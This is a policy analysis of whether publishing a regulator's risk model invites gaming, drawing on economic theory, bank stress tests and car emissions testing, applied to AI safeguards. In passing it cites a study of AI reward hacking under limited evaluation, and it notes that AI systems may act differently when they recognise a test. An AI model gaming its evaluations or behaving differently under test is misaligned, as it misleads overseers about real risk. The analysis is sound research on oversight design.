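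In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between what the model measures and the real risk. For example, systems with a certain kind of filter might have had few incidents only because careful developers tend to install it. If the regulator supplied the filter to everyone, careless developers would have it too, and the number of incidents might hardly change.

Adversarial Goodhart, in which another party has different goals from the regulator, fits the developer's case best. Manheim and Garrabrant describe one form, the cobra effect, named after a perhaps apocryphal scheme in colonial India that paid for dead cobras and led people to breed them. A regulator rewards good results on a measure, and the rewarded party improves its result by changing something the regulator had treated as fixed. In the running example, the developer changes how it divides safeguard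 effort between pathways. The division was even when the regulator built the model, and it became uneven only when the developer had a reason to change it.

Publishing a risk model mainly worsens adversarial errors, because the developer learns which parts of the model it can exploit. A regulator would face regressional and extremal errors even with a secret model, and publication could reduce the extremal ones if outsiders point out where the model lacks evidence.

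The harm from optimising a measure depends on the size of the gaps between the measure and the real goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which the gaps are small compared with the variation in the goal and optimising the measure remains useful. These results concern extreme optimisation, so they apply only loosely to a developer that makes one round of changes. But they suggest that a reference model can remain useful after a lot of tuning if it omits only minor pathways, but not if it omits a pathway larger than all the others combined.

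### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in employment contracts, where an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so teachers paid this way may neglect what the tests leave out.

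When one task is measurable and the other is not, they derive the best reward for the measured task:

Best reward = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + a term for risk)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The risk term grows with the noise in the measurement and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay.

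A regulator can apply the formula to one listed pathway at a time. Suppose each point of blocking gained on A or B lowers blocking on C by a point, and ignore the risk term. The best reward is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for work on B and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 for work on A. A regulator that could not measure C should reward progress on B weakly and should not reward progress on A.

The sign changes if work on a listed pathway also helps with the missing one. If each point gained on B also brought half a point on C, perhaps because the same filter catches both kinds of attack, the best reward for B would be 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The measured work would then deserve a larger reward than its direct effect alone would justify. The best reward therefore depends heavily on whether safeguards mostly protect against particular attacks or against misuse in general.

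Holmstrom and Milgrom also found cases in which the employer should not reward measured performance at all. A homeowner can easily measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. If the job is worthless without care, and the builder can move attention freely between care and speed, a fixed payment is best. The AI equivalent would be a regulator that used its model only to prompt questions. However, the result depends on the builder doing a reasonable amount of careful work without any bonus, and that assumption may not hold for a company racing to release its next system.

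They also find that an employer should restrict a worker's outside activities most tightly when performance on the main job is hard to measure. By the same logic, a regulator that cannot yet model a new type of product might limit its release instead of trying to reward safe behaviour in it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask result to AI systems. They prove that a system which responds to its evaluation and has limited effort will put too little of it into any aspect of quality that the evaluation leaves out. The size of the distortion depends on how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the system's behaviour. The same mathematics applies to companies. A developer that expected to pay for the damage on pathway C would have a reason to protect that pathway whether or not the regulator counted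 it.

Wang and Huang add that the unmeasured part can grow quickly. A system with 10 tools has 45 pairs that might interact, and one with 20 tools has 190. If a fixed share of those pairs creates something new to check, and the evaluation budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the fraction evaluators cover shrinks towards zero as tools are added. A regulator that adds pathways to its model one by one could fall behind in the same way, though nobody has shown that dangerous pathways multiply as fast as pairs of tools.

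### Tuning, improvement and published rules

Computer scientists have a separate literature, called strategic classification, on how people respond to published decision rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change how they look to the Jury. The Contestant makes a change only if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The paper's example is a school that admits children partly on the number of books at home, since that number predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

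Suppose that meeting the $15 million threshold is worth $5 million to a developer, and that tuning costs $0.5 million for each $1 million it takes off the score. Any developer whose score is less than $10 million above the threshold will then tune its score to meet it. The regulator could compensate by publishing a threshold of $5 million. But a developer with an untuned score of $14 million, which should pass without tuning, would then have to spend $4.5 million to meet the new threshold.

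The Jury in this game wants to classify people as they were before they responded, so any response counts as gaming. That assumption is too pessimistic for a risk regulator, because a developer that sees the risk model and makes its system safer has done what the regulator wanted.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) say that a rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise, on average, the quality it is meant to measure, and that otherwise it encourages gaming. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to free software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers only tend to contribute more, the rule encourages gaming, because applicants can look better by contributing more without becoming better programmers.

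By this test, the developer that moved staff away from C was gaming, because real harm rose by $1 million, and the developer that improved everything was not. The case where blocking on C fell to 70% would count as improvement because real harm fell, but a regulator should treat the $8 million of improvement that was only apparent as tuning.

Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must already know, at least implicitly, what causes what. Past data alone is usually not enough to establish this. A regulator may see that systems with a high share blocked have few incidents, but before rewarding a higher share it needs evidence, for instance from experiments, that raising the share prevents attacks.

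In one of their examples, a rule that measures only a symptom of quality still leads people to improve, because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than faking the symptom. They do not conclude that a rule must measure causes directly.

### When publication makes systems safer

A developer that has seen the risk model will look for the easiest way to meet its threshold. Publishing the model therefore helps when the easiest way is to reduce the real risk.

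*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when this is possible. In its classroom example, a student can cheat on a test, copy homework or study. Cheating raises the test mark more than studying would, and copying does the same for the homework mark, but studying raises both.

Safeguards can work in the same way. Suppose the developer has to raise blocking by ten percentage points on both A and B. A month's work on a narrow fix adds three points on one pathway. A month's work on a general safeguard, such as better detection of malicious users, adds two points on every pathway, including C. The narrow fixes would take 6.7 months and the general safeguard would take five, so the developer chooses the general safeguard. Blocking on C then rises to 90% as well, even though neither the regulator nor the developer was thinking about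 C. If the general safeguard added only one point a month, it would take ten months, and the developer would choose the narrow fixes.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition for cases like this one uses a ratio for each measured quantity, which is what a unit of honest effort adds divided by what a unit of gaming adds. In the example, these ratios sum to 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. If the sum is at least 1, some weighting of the measures will lead people to put all their effort into honest work. If it is below 1, as it is when the general safeguard adds only one point a month, no scoring rule that rewards better measurements can do so.

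Adding pathways to the model raises the sum. With four listed pathways, the sum reaches 4/3 even for the weaker general safeguard, because that safeguard would take ten months and four narrow fixes would take more than 13. Developers may therefore find a broad published model harder to tune to than a narrow one, even though they can see all of it.

The weights still have to be right. If the developer only has to reduce the total modelled harm, a month of narrow work on B counts as much as a month on the stronger general safeguard. The narrow work removes $3 million from B, while the general safeguard removes $1 million from A and $2 million from B. The developer then has no reason to prefer the general safeguard. It would have a reason if the regulator set separate thresholds of $5 million for A and $10 million for B.

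Repeated assessment can also favour real safety, because improvements may last. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, study a series of tests in which people keep part of any real improvement but have to repeat their gaming each time. They prove that nobody will ever choose to improve if

(1 − βγ) × cost of improvement > cost of gaming

where β is how much people value a reward in the next period compared with one now, and γ is the share of an improvement that survives until then. In a single test, improvement loses whenever it costs more than gaming. If improvement costs three times as much, β is 0.9 and γ is 0.9, the left side is only 0.57 times the cost of gaming, so a well-designed series of tests can make improvement worthwhile. If γ falls to 0.5, the left side rises to 1.65 times the cost of gaming, and no design will work.

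The design matters even when people can improve. In the simplest version of the model, when the threshold is above a certain height, people game it if they can reach it and give up if they can't. A related paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), notes that under some rules completely unqualified people can reach very high levels by gaming alone.

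The value of γ is uncertain for AI, because a developer that releases a new system every few months may be able to carry its safeguards over or may have to rebuild many of them. Tuning can also last, contrary to the model's assumption. A filter fitted to a published set of test requests will keep producing good scores until the regulator changes the requests.

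## What banks did as stress-test scenarios and models were disclosed

The Federal Reserve has tested large US banks with its own risk models every year for more than a decade, and it has disclosed more about those models over time. The banks' behaviour shows how much firms can do with partial knowledge of a model. There is far less evidence about full disclosure, which began only in October 2025.

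The stress test began as an emergency measure in 2009, when investors did not know which banks could survive the mortgage crisis. Officials projected the losses of 19 large financial institutions in a recession deeper than forecasters expected. Ten of the 19 had to raise a total of $75 billion (Barr 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). The Fed later made the test annual and began to project most of the losses with its own models.

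### From a recession to a capital requirement

The Fed's 21 component models project each bank's capital over nine quarters, and the fall in its capital ratio feeds into its requirement. Many of the loan models multiply three quantities:

Expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default × amount owed

If 6% of a $10 billion mortgage portfolio defaults in the scenario, and the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan, the projected loss is $240 million. The model's coefficients determine how much the 6% default rate would change if unemployment rose further or house prices fell less.

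The Fed also assumes that a bank's balance sheet stays the same for all nine quarters, so that no bank can pass by planning to stop lending. As a side effect, the result depends heavily on what the bank holds on a single date.

### What banks knew at each stage

| Period | Scenarios | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2018 | A policy statement on how the Fed designs recessions, and the year's scenario by mid-February | An outline of the models in an appendix to the results |
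| 2019 to mid-2025 | The same, plus a formula for house prices | Structure, key variables, and loss rates for some hypothetical loan portfolios |
| From October 2025 | Proposed scenarios open to comment, with guides for more variables | All equations, variables and coefficients, with each model's assumptions, limitations and alternatives |

Before the recent reforms, the Fed used each bank's balance sheet as of 31 December and released the scenario by 15 February, so banks saw the exact scenario only after the balance sheet that determined most of their result was fixed. But they could guess its general shape. In its 2013 policy statement, the Fed said it would model the scenario on post-war US recessions, first choosing a path for unemployment and then making other variables move with it. Barr says the Fed normally sets peak unemployment at 10% or more.

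Banks also knew a good deal about the models. From 2019, banks could compare the Fed's loss rates for hypothetical portfolios with their own estimates to see roughly where the Fed was more lenient. The Fed explained material changes to its models and phased them in over two years.

The Federal Reserve disclosed much more in October 2025. Its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* page offers the equations, spreadsheets of the market shocks and files of the historical data. The final rules of September 2026, which according to Bao largely follow the 2025 proposal, made such disclosure a regular practice. The Fed expects the rules to have no material effect on the overall level of capital. Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience. On the same day, the Fed asked for comments on a new model of noninterest income, such as fees.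 This was one of the areas where Barr had objected to the use of banks' own figures.

### Predicting a secret test

Banks could predict their results without knowing the models' equations. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the published results of the first four rounds, when the models were known only in outline. For the banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could therefore have predicted its 2014 losses quite closely from its 2013 losses and the average change across banks. Losses under the two stress scenarios used in 2014 were also highly correlated, and Glasserman and Tangirala suggested that more varied scenarios would yield more information.

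A predictable stress test may still be accurate, because loan books change slowly and a good model would give similar results from year to year. A bank that can predict its loss if it changes nothing still doesn't know which change would reduce that loss, but it can learn this from its scores.

Suppose the AI regulator in the running example keeps its whole model secret and tells the developer only its total score, $30 million. The developer improves blocking on pathway A from 80% to 90%, and its next score is $25 million. It does the same on B, and the score falls to $15 million. It does the same on C, and the score stays at $15 million. From these four scores, the developer can work out that each percentage point of blocking lowers the score by $0.5 million on A, by $1 million on B and not at all on C. It has therefore learned that the model leaves out C, without seeing the model's equations.

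Real scores are harder to interpret because the scenario, the model and the firm's business all change between assessments. A bank gets only one official result a year, although many of the largest banks also run the same scenario through their own models and can compare the losses. An AI developer that submitted several systems a year would learn faster, and one that could test designs on the regulator's model before submitting them would learn faster still.

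### Hedges against the scenario

In the late 2010s some banks began to buy what Barr calls "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. The hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Barr argues that they offered no credible protection, because they would have become too expensive to renew as a real recession approached.

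A hypothetical bank pays $5 million for a three-month contract that pays $1 billion if share prices halve. In a stress test that assumes an immediate crash, the contract cuts the bank's projected losses by $1 billion. In a recession that takes a year to develop, it doesn't reduce the bank's losses, because it expires before share prices have fallen far enough to trigger the payment. By then, a new contract costs many times as much.

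Barr opposes disclosure, names no banks and gives no total. But the Fed supervised these banks and could see their positions, and he says supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. His account of the hedges is therefore fairly good evidence that some banks tuned their positions to the tests, but it doesn't show how much capital the banking system lost as a result.

Barr uses the example to argue that full disclosure would make gaming easier. The example also shows that banks could game the test while the Fed withheld its equations. They needed to know that the scenario would be a deep recession, which the Fed had told them in 2013, and to expect the Fed to count the hedges.

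The hedges also predate the stress capital buffer, which the Fed introduced in 2020. Until then the test did not set a bank's basic capital requirement, but the Fed could restrict dividends and share buybacks if a bank did badly. If an AI regulator used its model only for informal supervision, developers would still have a reason to tune whenever a bad score could delay a release or lead to a costly investigation.

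### Window dressing

A bank can also make its balance sheet look safer around the test date and undo the changes afterwards, a practice known as window dressing. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) compared US banks that took the tests with banks that did not. Capital ratios rose more at the tested banks in the quarter when a test began, and the difference reversed in the following quarters. Sahin (2020), summarising an earlier version of the study, reports that the tested banks also lowered their dividends significantly more than the others.

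The reversal matters because a lasting cut in dividends would leave a bank with more capital, which would be an improvement. Comparing the two groups also rules out explanations that apply to all banks, such as a change in the economy. But the tested banks are much larger than the rest, and large banks have other reasons to look safe at particular times of year, such as capital surcharges that depend on their size. The pattern fits window dressing, though the tests may not explain all of it.

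To window-dress, banks need to know only the date on which the Fed will measure their positions. The Fed used the same date every year for most of the balance sheet. For trading positions, it chose a date between 1 October and 1 March. In 2025 it proposed extending that period to a full year, partly to discourage window dressing.

### When European banks revised their own models

Banks in the European Union have more influence over their results than US banks because they make the first estimate themselves. The European Banking Authority (EBA) publishes a baseline scenario and an adverse one, and each bank projects its own losses and capital over three years. Supervisors then scrutinise the projections and compare them with their own benchmarks (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018, *How EU banks modelled their stress away*). This process is more like an AI regulator using a reference model to check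 developers' estimates than the US test is.

Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, examined how banks' projected loan losses changed between the 2014 and 2016 tests. A bank's projection can change because the scenario differs, the riskiness of its loans has changed, or it has revised its models. To separate these causes, Niepmann and Stebunovs used the detailed results that the EBA publishes and estimated what each bank would have projected in 2016 if it had kept its 2014 models.

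An invented example with two banks, whose loans are equally risky in both years, shows the calculation:

| | Bank X | Bank Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rate projected in 2014 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2016 scenario with the 2014 models | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| 2016 scenario with the 2016 models | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Effect of the model changes | −2.4 points | −0.2 points |

The new scenario would have hurt Bank X much more than Bank Y, but the model changes removed most of the difference. Niepmann and Stebunovs found the same pattern in real data: model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario. As a result, losses varied less from one test to the next than they would have from the scenario changes alone. The model changes were larger at banks that relied more on the internal ratings-based approach, under which a bank uses its own models to calculate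 the capital it must hold against its loans.

A statistical error could produce a similar pattern. Suppose Bank X's old models would have projected losses of 5%, but the researchers estimated 7%. Bank X would then seem to have avoided a large rise in projected losses by revising its models, when the revision lowered projected losses by only 0.4 points. However, the estimated model changes helped explain how markets reacted to different banks' results, which would be surprising if the estimates were mostly error. Even if the estimates are accurate, banks may have had good reasons to revise their models, including criticism from supervisors.

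Earlier research on the European tests was more reassuring. Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017) used similar methods and found the 2011 and 2014 tests informative and unbiased, as Niepmann and Stebunovs note in a presentation of their own work. The two conclusions are compatible because projections can be right on average in any one year even if the banks facing the largest increases revise their models in their own favour before the next.

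The European banks knew the scenario and controlled the models, so they could have made these changes even if the supervisors' benchmarks had been completely secret. An AI regulator would face the same problem with any developer that revised its estimate, and would need to compare the developer's old and new methods on the same system. If the developer submitted only its latest figure, the regulator could not tell whether the system had become safer or the developer had switched to a more favourable calculation.

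The Federal Reserve cites this study in its 2025 notice to support disclosure. It argues that people will trust a published model more because neither firms nor supervisors can easily adjust it to get the answer they want. That is a reasonable lesson from Europe, where banks used their own flexible models, but it does not address the risk that firms will adjust their business to suit a fixed, public model.

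### When banks changed what they lent

Banks also responded to the US test by reducing real risk. *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2021) uses data on individual loans up to 2016, when new international capital rules would have blurred the effect of the tests. Banks cut lending most on the loans that added most to their stress-test losses, as supervisors wanted. The cuts also substantially reduced investment growth at companies that borrowed from banks with worse test results.

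Even with only an outline of the models, banks could tell which loans produced large losses in the test and adjust. Banks became safer where the Fed's models ranked loans correctly. With the coefficients, banks can adjust more precisely, whether the models are right or wrong.

*Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (2019), an earlier study by Bräuning and Fillat, had identified a possible drawback: after the tests began, the largest banks' portfolios became more alike, and banks with poor results moved towards the portfolios of banks with good ones. Each bank spread its lending more widely, but in similar ways, so the banks as a group became more concentrated. This convergence began while the equations were still secret, probably because the published results showed banks whom to imitate.

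### Barr's objections and the Board's analysis

Barr compares publishing the models and scenarios to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". In a statement opposing the 2025 proposal, he predicted that banks would use more window dressing and temporary hedges. He also expected them to move into assets whose risk is lower in the Fed's models than in the banks' own assessments.

Banks had already managed the first two with partial information. The third depends much more on the detail released in 2025, and Barr's own criticisms of the new models suggest where it could happen. He objects, for instance, that the proposed mortgage model leaves out regional variation in losses. Suppose that in a severe recession 4% of mortgages would default in one region and 8% in another, but the model assumes 6% in both. If the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan, the losses on $10 billion of mortgages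 look like this:

| | Modelled loss | Real loss in the recession |
|---|---|---|
| Safer region | $240 million | $160 million |
| Riskier region | $240 million | $320 million |

A bank that moved $10 billion of lending from the safer region to the riskier one could charge higher interest. Its real loss in a recession would double, but its score would not change. A firm that already meets a threshold can therefore use a published model to find where it can take more risk without worsening its score, whereas in the other examples of tuning, a developer tries to get under a threshold.

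No study has yet shown banks doing this with the published models, and they may have done some of it before the models were published. A bank with its own regional data and the loss rates disclosed since 2019 could have suspected such a gap, but the full documentation lets it check whether the gap exists.

The Federal Reserve Board agrees with much of this in the economic analysis in its 2025 notice. It acknowledges that disclosure could make it easier for banks to minimise their capital requirements, and that risks could then build up where the models are too lenient. Banks may also have a stronger incentive to window-dress and less reason to measure their own risks. The Board also warns of model monoculture, in which all banks rely on the regulator's model and share its blind spots. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, raised the same concern in a 2013 speech about how much of the models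 to reveal.

The Board nevertheless concluded that the benefits justified the costs. It calculated how its proposed changes to the models would have affected banks' projected capital in the 2024 and 2025 tests. But, as Barr complained, it did not estimate how much capital would be lost if banks gamed the tests. Its conclusion therefore depends on a judgement that this unmeasured loss is smaller than the benefits, which are also mostly unmeasured.

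By Barr's figure of about $115 billion per percentage point, if gaming reduced the average projected fall in capital ratios by a tenth of a point, banks might need about $11.5 billion less capital. The true figure could be lower, because a bank whose buffer is already at the 2.5% minimum gains nothing from a better score. Before publishing a model, a regulator could estimate an upper limit on the effect of gaming by asking its staff to find the easiest ways to lower a firm's score without reducing its risk.

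Barr's strongest procedural argument is that the Fed cannot take its disclosure back. If banks game the tests more than expected, the Fed can restore secrecy only by changing the models substantially. It published the models in full when it asked for comments, before it had heard whether people thought full disclosure was a good idea. A regulator that releases information in stages can still stop, but critics wait longer for the material they need to find errors.

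Barr also predicted that requiring the Fed to consult on changes would make its models slow to adapt, as happened with the government's stress test of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008. The Board lists the same risk among the drawbacks. When the Fed froze banks' buffers in February 2026, Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this the stagnation he had warned of. The freeze was a temporary measure during the switch to the new system, so it is weak evidence about how quickly the Fed will update its models in normal years.

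As an alternative, Barr would separate the test from capital requirements. General rules would set each bank's buffer, with extra capital for banks that trade heavily, and the Fed would use the test to look for weaknesses under several scenarios. He argues that this would remove the legal reason to publish the models for comment. Banks would also have less to gain from gaming the results. The drawback is that two banks with very different risks could face the same requirement, and Barr would let the Fed set requirements for individual banks only in exceptional cases. Bao reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, made a similar proposal after the final vote.

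### The first year of full disclosure

By December 2026 the Fed had not yet used the published models to set any bank's capital requirement, because the freeze was still in force. It ran the 2026 test with the methodology it had described in June 2025. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the results, released in June, showed the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since the Fed reformed the test in 2020.

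Banks had a chance to adjust their balance sheets to the test. The Fed released its models and proposed scenarios on 24 October 2025, more than two months before the date of the balance sheets it would test. It didn't announce the freeze until February, so during those two months banks could have expected the results to affect their requirements. But a mild scenario would be a simpler explanation for the good results, and Barr considered the 2026 scenario milder than most. Banks that had studied the proposed new models would also have been preparing for a partly different test. One set of totals isn't enough to separate these effects.

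The next annual results are due in June 2027. A change in the total would again have several possible causes, so researchers would learn more from changes in what banks hold. If banks are tuning their holdings to the Fed's models, those holdings should grow fastest where the Fed's published loss rates are lower than the banks' own estimates. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern if banks mainly use the models to plan. The Fed already collects much of the data needed to test this.

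### How far the banks' experience applies to AI

Like banks, AI developers could tune to the assessment without seeing the regulator's equations. A developer could time its safeguards if it knew only the assessment date, and add a narrow defence if it knew only the general type of attack in the model. It could revise the assumptions in its own estimate without knowing either. Keeping equations and parameters secret would do little to stop this tuning.

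The comparison is weaker on how much harm tuning does, because capital absorbs losses from any source, including ones that the Fed's models omit. The largest banks have raised their capital ratios from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the financial crisis, and Barr, despite his criticism, gives the stress tests part of the credit. A bank that games the test therefore still has substantial capital to absorb other losses. Many AI safeguards work only against particular kinds of misuse, so a developer that concentrates on listed pathways may have no protection against the others.

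Tested banks also give supervisors data on individual mortgages every month and on their trading positions every quarter, which helps supervisors notice an unusual hedge. An AI regulator that received only an annual risk estimate and a few test scores could miss the equivalent, such as a filter that a developer had fitted to one test.

A bank can buy a hedge in a day, while retraining a large AI system takes far longer, so setting the assessment date at short notice might stop developers from doing some tuning. But a developer can change a released product's filters, usage limits or settings almost as quickly as a bank can trade, and those safeguards directly affect the share of attempts blocked.

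Tuning would also be harder to study among AI developers than among banks. Cornett and colleagues could compare tested banks with untested ones, and Niepmann and Stebunovs could compare banks that a new scenario affected differently. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, too few for reliable statistics, and a regulator would probably assess all of them, leaving no untested group. The regulator would have to look for tuning inside each company by examining what changed in the system or the calculation when the score improved.

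## What happened when car makers and AI developers knew the test

Cars are a closer parallel to AI systems than bank portfolios are, because a car maker designs the product that the regulator tests. The evidence on cars is also unusually good, since drivers' records show how much fuel cars use outside the test. No similar records exist for attacks carried out with AI, so AI researchers mostly compare one test result with another.

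### A laboratory test that everyone knew

Until 2017 the European Union measured cars' fuel use with a laboratory procedure called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on rollers while instruments analysed the exhaust. This gave both fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, because nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes CO2. Testers set the rollers' resistance by first letting the car coast on an outdoor track. Regulators last amended the procedure in the 1990s, so engineers had many years to learn it.

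For much of that time, a good test result got a car maker little more than a better label in the showroom. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each maker's new cars. It adopted the limit in 2009 and enforced it from 2012. No maker met the limit when the EU announced it, and if makers had not cut their emissions, the fine would have averaged €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to tax cars based on their official emissions.

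Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used fuel-card records from more than 250,000 Dutch drivers, most of them in company cars, to see how the makers responded. Cars built before 2007 used slightly more fuel than their official figures, by a fairly stable margin. The gap then rose steeply at every maker, averaging over 50% for 2014 models. About 65% of the improvement in official figures since the policy began was false, so if a car's official emissions fell by 20 grams per kilometre, its real emissions fell by only about 7.

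The test was just as public before 2007 as afterwards, but car makers began to exploit what they knew about it when lower test results started to save them money. An AI regulator that published its risk model for a trial period without penalties might therefore see developers do little to exploit it, and wrongly conclude that publication was safe.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, found the same trend across Europe. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Mock and colleagues, 2017) analysed data on about 1.1 million cars from eight countries. The gap, meaning the percentage by which real emissions exceed the official figure, grew from 9% for cars built in 2001 to 42% for those built in 2016. Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell 31%, from 170 to 118 grams per kilometre. With the gap added back, average emissions fell only about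 10%, from roughly 185 to 168 grams. Earlier ICCT work had found that a model's gap tended to jump when its maker redesigned it, which suggests that the makers caused the growing gap, rather than changes in how people drove.

The ICCT's 2015 edition, by Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues (2015), in *From Laboratory to Road*, estimated where the gap for 2014 cars came from:

| Source of the gap | Approximate share | Examples |
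|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | More than half | Battery charge, special driving techniques, parts that production cars lack |
| Coasting test | A quarter | Choice of track, choice and preparation of tyres |
| Technologies that do better in the test than on the road | A tenth | Engines that switch off when the car stops |
| Equipment that the test ignores or counts only partly | A tenth | Air conditioning, entertainment systems |

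Testers could tape over the seams in the bodywork, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres before the coasting test. These changes apply only to the test car, so they are tuning to the test. An engine that switches off at traffic lights also saves some fuel on the road, so it is partly an improvement. Leaving the air conditioning off is a flaw in the test, and it would have produced a gap between test results and fuel use on the road even if no maker had tried to exploit it.

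In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers usually gained from the tuning. It costs less than building a more efficient car, and makers passed part of the saving on in lower prices, which outweighed what buyers lost by being misled. The losses fell on everyone affected by the extra CO2. Similarly, narrow safeguards may give an AI developer's customers a cheaper or less restrictive system while the harm falls on the victims of attacks, so a regulator should not expect customers to complain.

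### Volkswagen

The methods in the table mostly exploited loopholes in the rules, but Volkswagen broke the law. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) accused the company of cheating on US tests for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. As CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

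The software turned the emissions controls fully on whenever it detected signs that the car was being tested on rollers, so it would have worked just as well if the regulators had kept the emissions limit secret. The cheating came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody has programmed them to.

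### A better test, also public

From September 2017 the EU replaced the old procedure with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure, which has more realistic driving and stricter rules. Makers know the new test as well as they knew the old one. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, compared results from both tests with the records of drivers who log their fuel on a German website. For cars registered in 2018, the gap between the test results and the drivers' records was 30% for the old test and about 8% for the new one. The EU removed nearly three-quarters of the gap by making the test more like real driving, without keeping any of it secret.

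Europe also began testing cars on public roads for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. It left CO2 out of those tests, but since 2021 new cars have had to carry a meter that records their fuel use over their lifetime. The European Commission compares the readings with the official figures, which national authorities must also check by testing cars already in use.

The Commission's first results from the meters, for cars registered in 2021, showed a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. With more data, Díaz and colleagues put the 2021 gap at about 18% for both fuels, including non-plug-in hybrids, and the 2023 gap at 19%. That rise is small, especially as the meters had supplied data on only 13% of the 2023 cars. But the German drivers' records also show the gap rising slowly, from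 8% in 2018 to about 12% in 2023, before levelling off in 2024.

In 2015, Tietge and colleagues expected new loopholes to push the gap under the new test to about 31% by 2025. Carmakers seem to have found fewer loopholes than the ICCT feared, or used them less. The meters may have helped, because the Commission has to consider adjusting carmakers' results from 2030 if the gap keeps growing.

The EU can't fully correct for the gap by tightening the limit, because the gap differs between makers. From 2021 to 2023 it averaged 9% at Toyota and 26% at Renault and Fiat, so any single correction would be too harsh on one maker or too lenient on another. An AI regulator that marked up every developer's score by the same amount would have the same problem.

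### One wrong number

The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on a mains-charged battery and an engine. Díaz and colleagues found that it grew from 265% for 2021 cars to 401% for 2023 cars. The main reason is that the official calculation overestimates the share of driving that owners do on electricity. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) wants stricter rules for these cars, but it uses official data. T&E's *Real-world CO₂ emissions of PHEVs are, on average, five times the official* reports that the calculation assumed a share of 84%, while the road data showed 27%.

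For example, a hypothetical car might emit 100 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. Its official figure would be 16 grams per kilometre with an 84% electric share, but it would emit 73 grams with a 27% share.

In September 2026, the European Environment Agency released the latest official data, with readings from 9.9 million cars and vans registered between 2021 and 2024. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives figures for 2024 plug-in hybrids of 145 grams on the road and 24 in the official test. The EU has already lowered the assumed electric share for new models once and has scheduled another correction for 2027, which car makers are lobbying to cancel. The German research group Öko-Institut says the corrections already in law would narrow the gap considerably but not close it.

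A developer that found such an error in a risk model could sell more of whatever the model undercounts, without having to fit anything to a test. Similarly, a bank could lend more in a region where the Federal Reserve's models assume too few defaults. Secrecy would have done little to prevent this with plug-in hybrids, because makers could see from the official ratings how well these cars scored. But outsiders needed to know the assumed share before they could show it was wrong.

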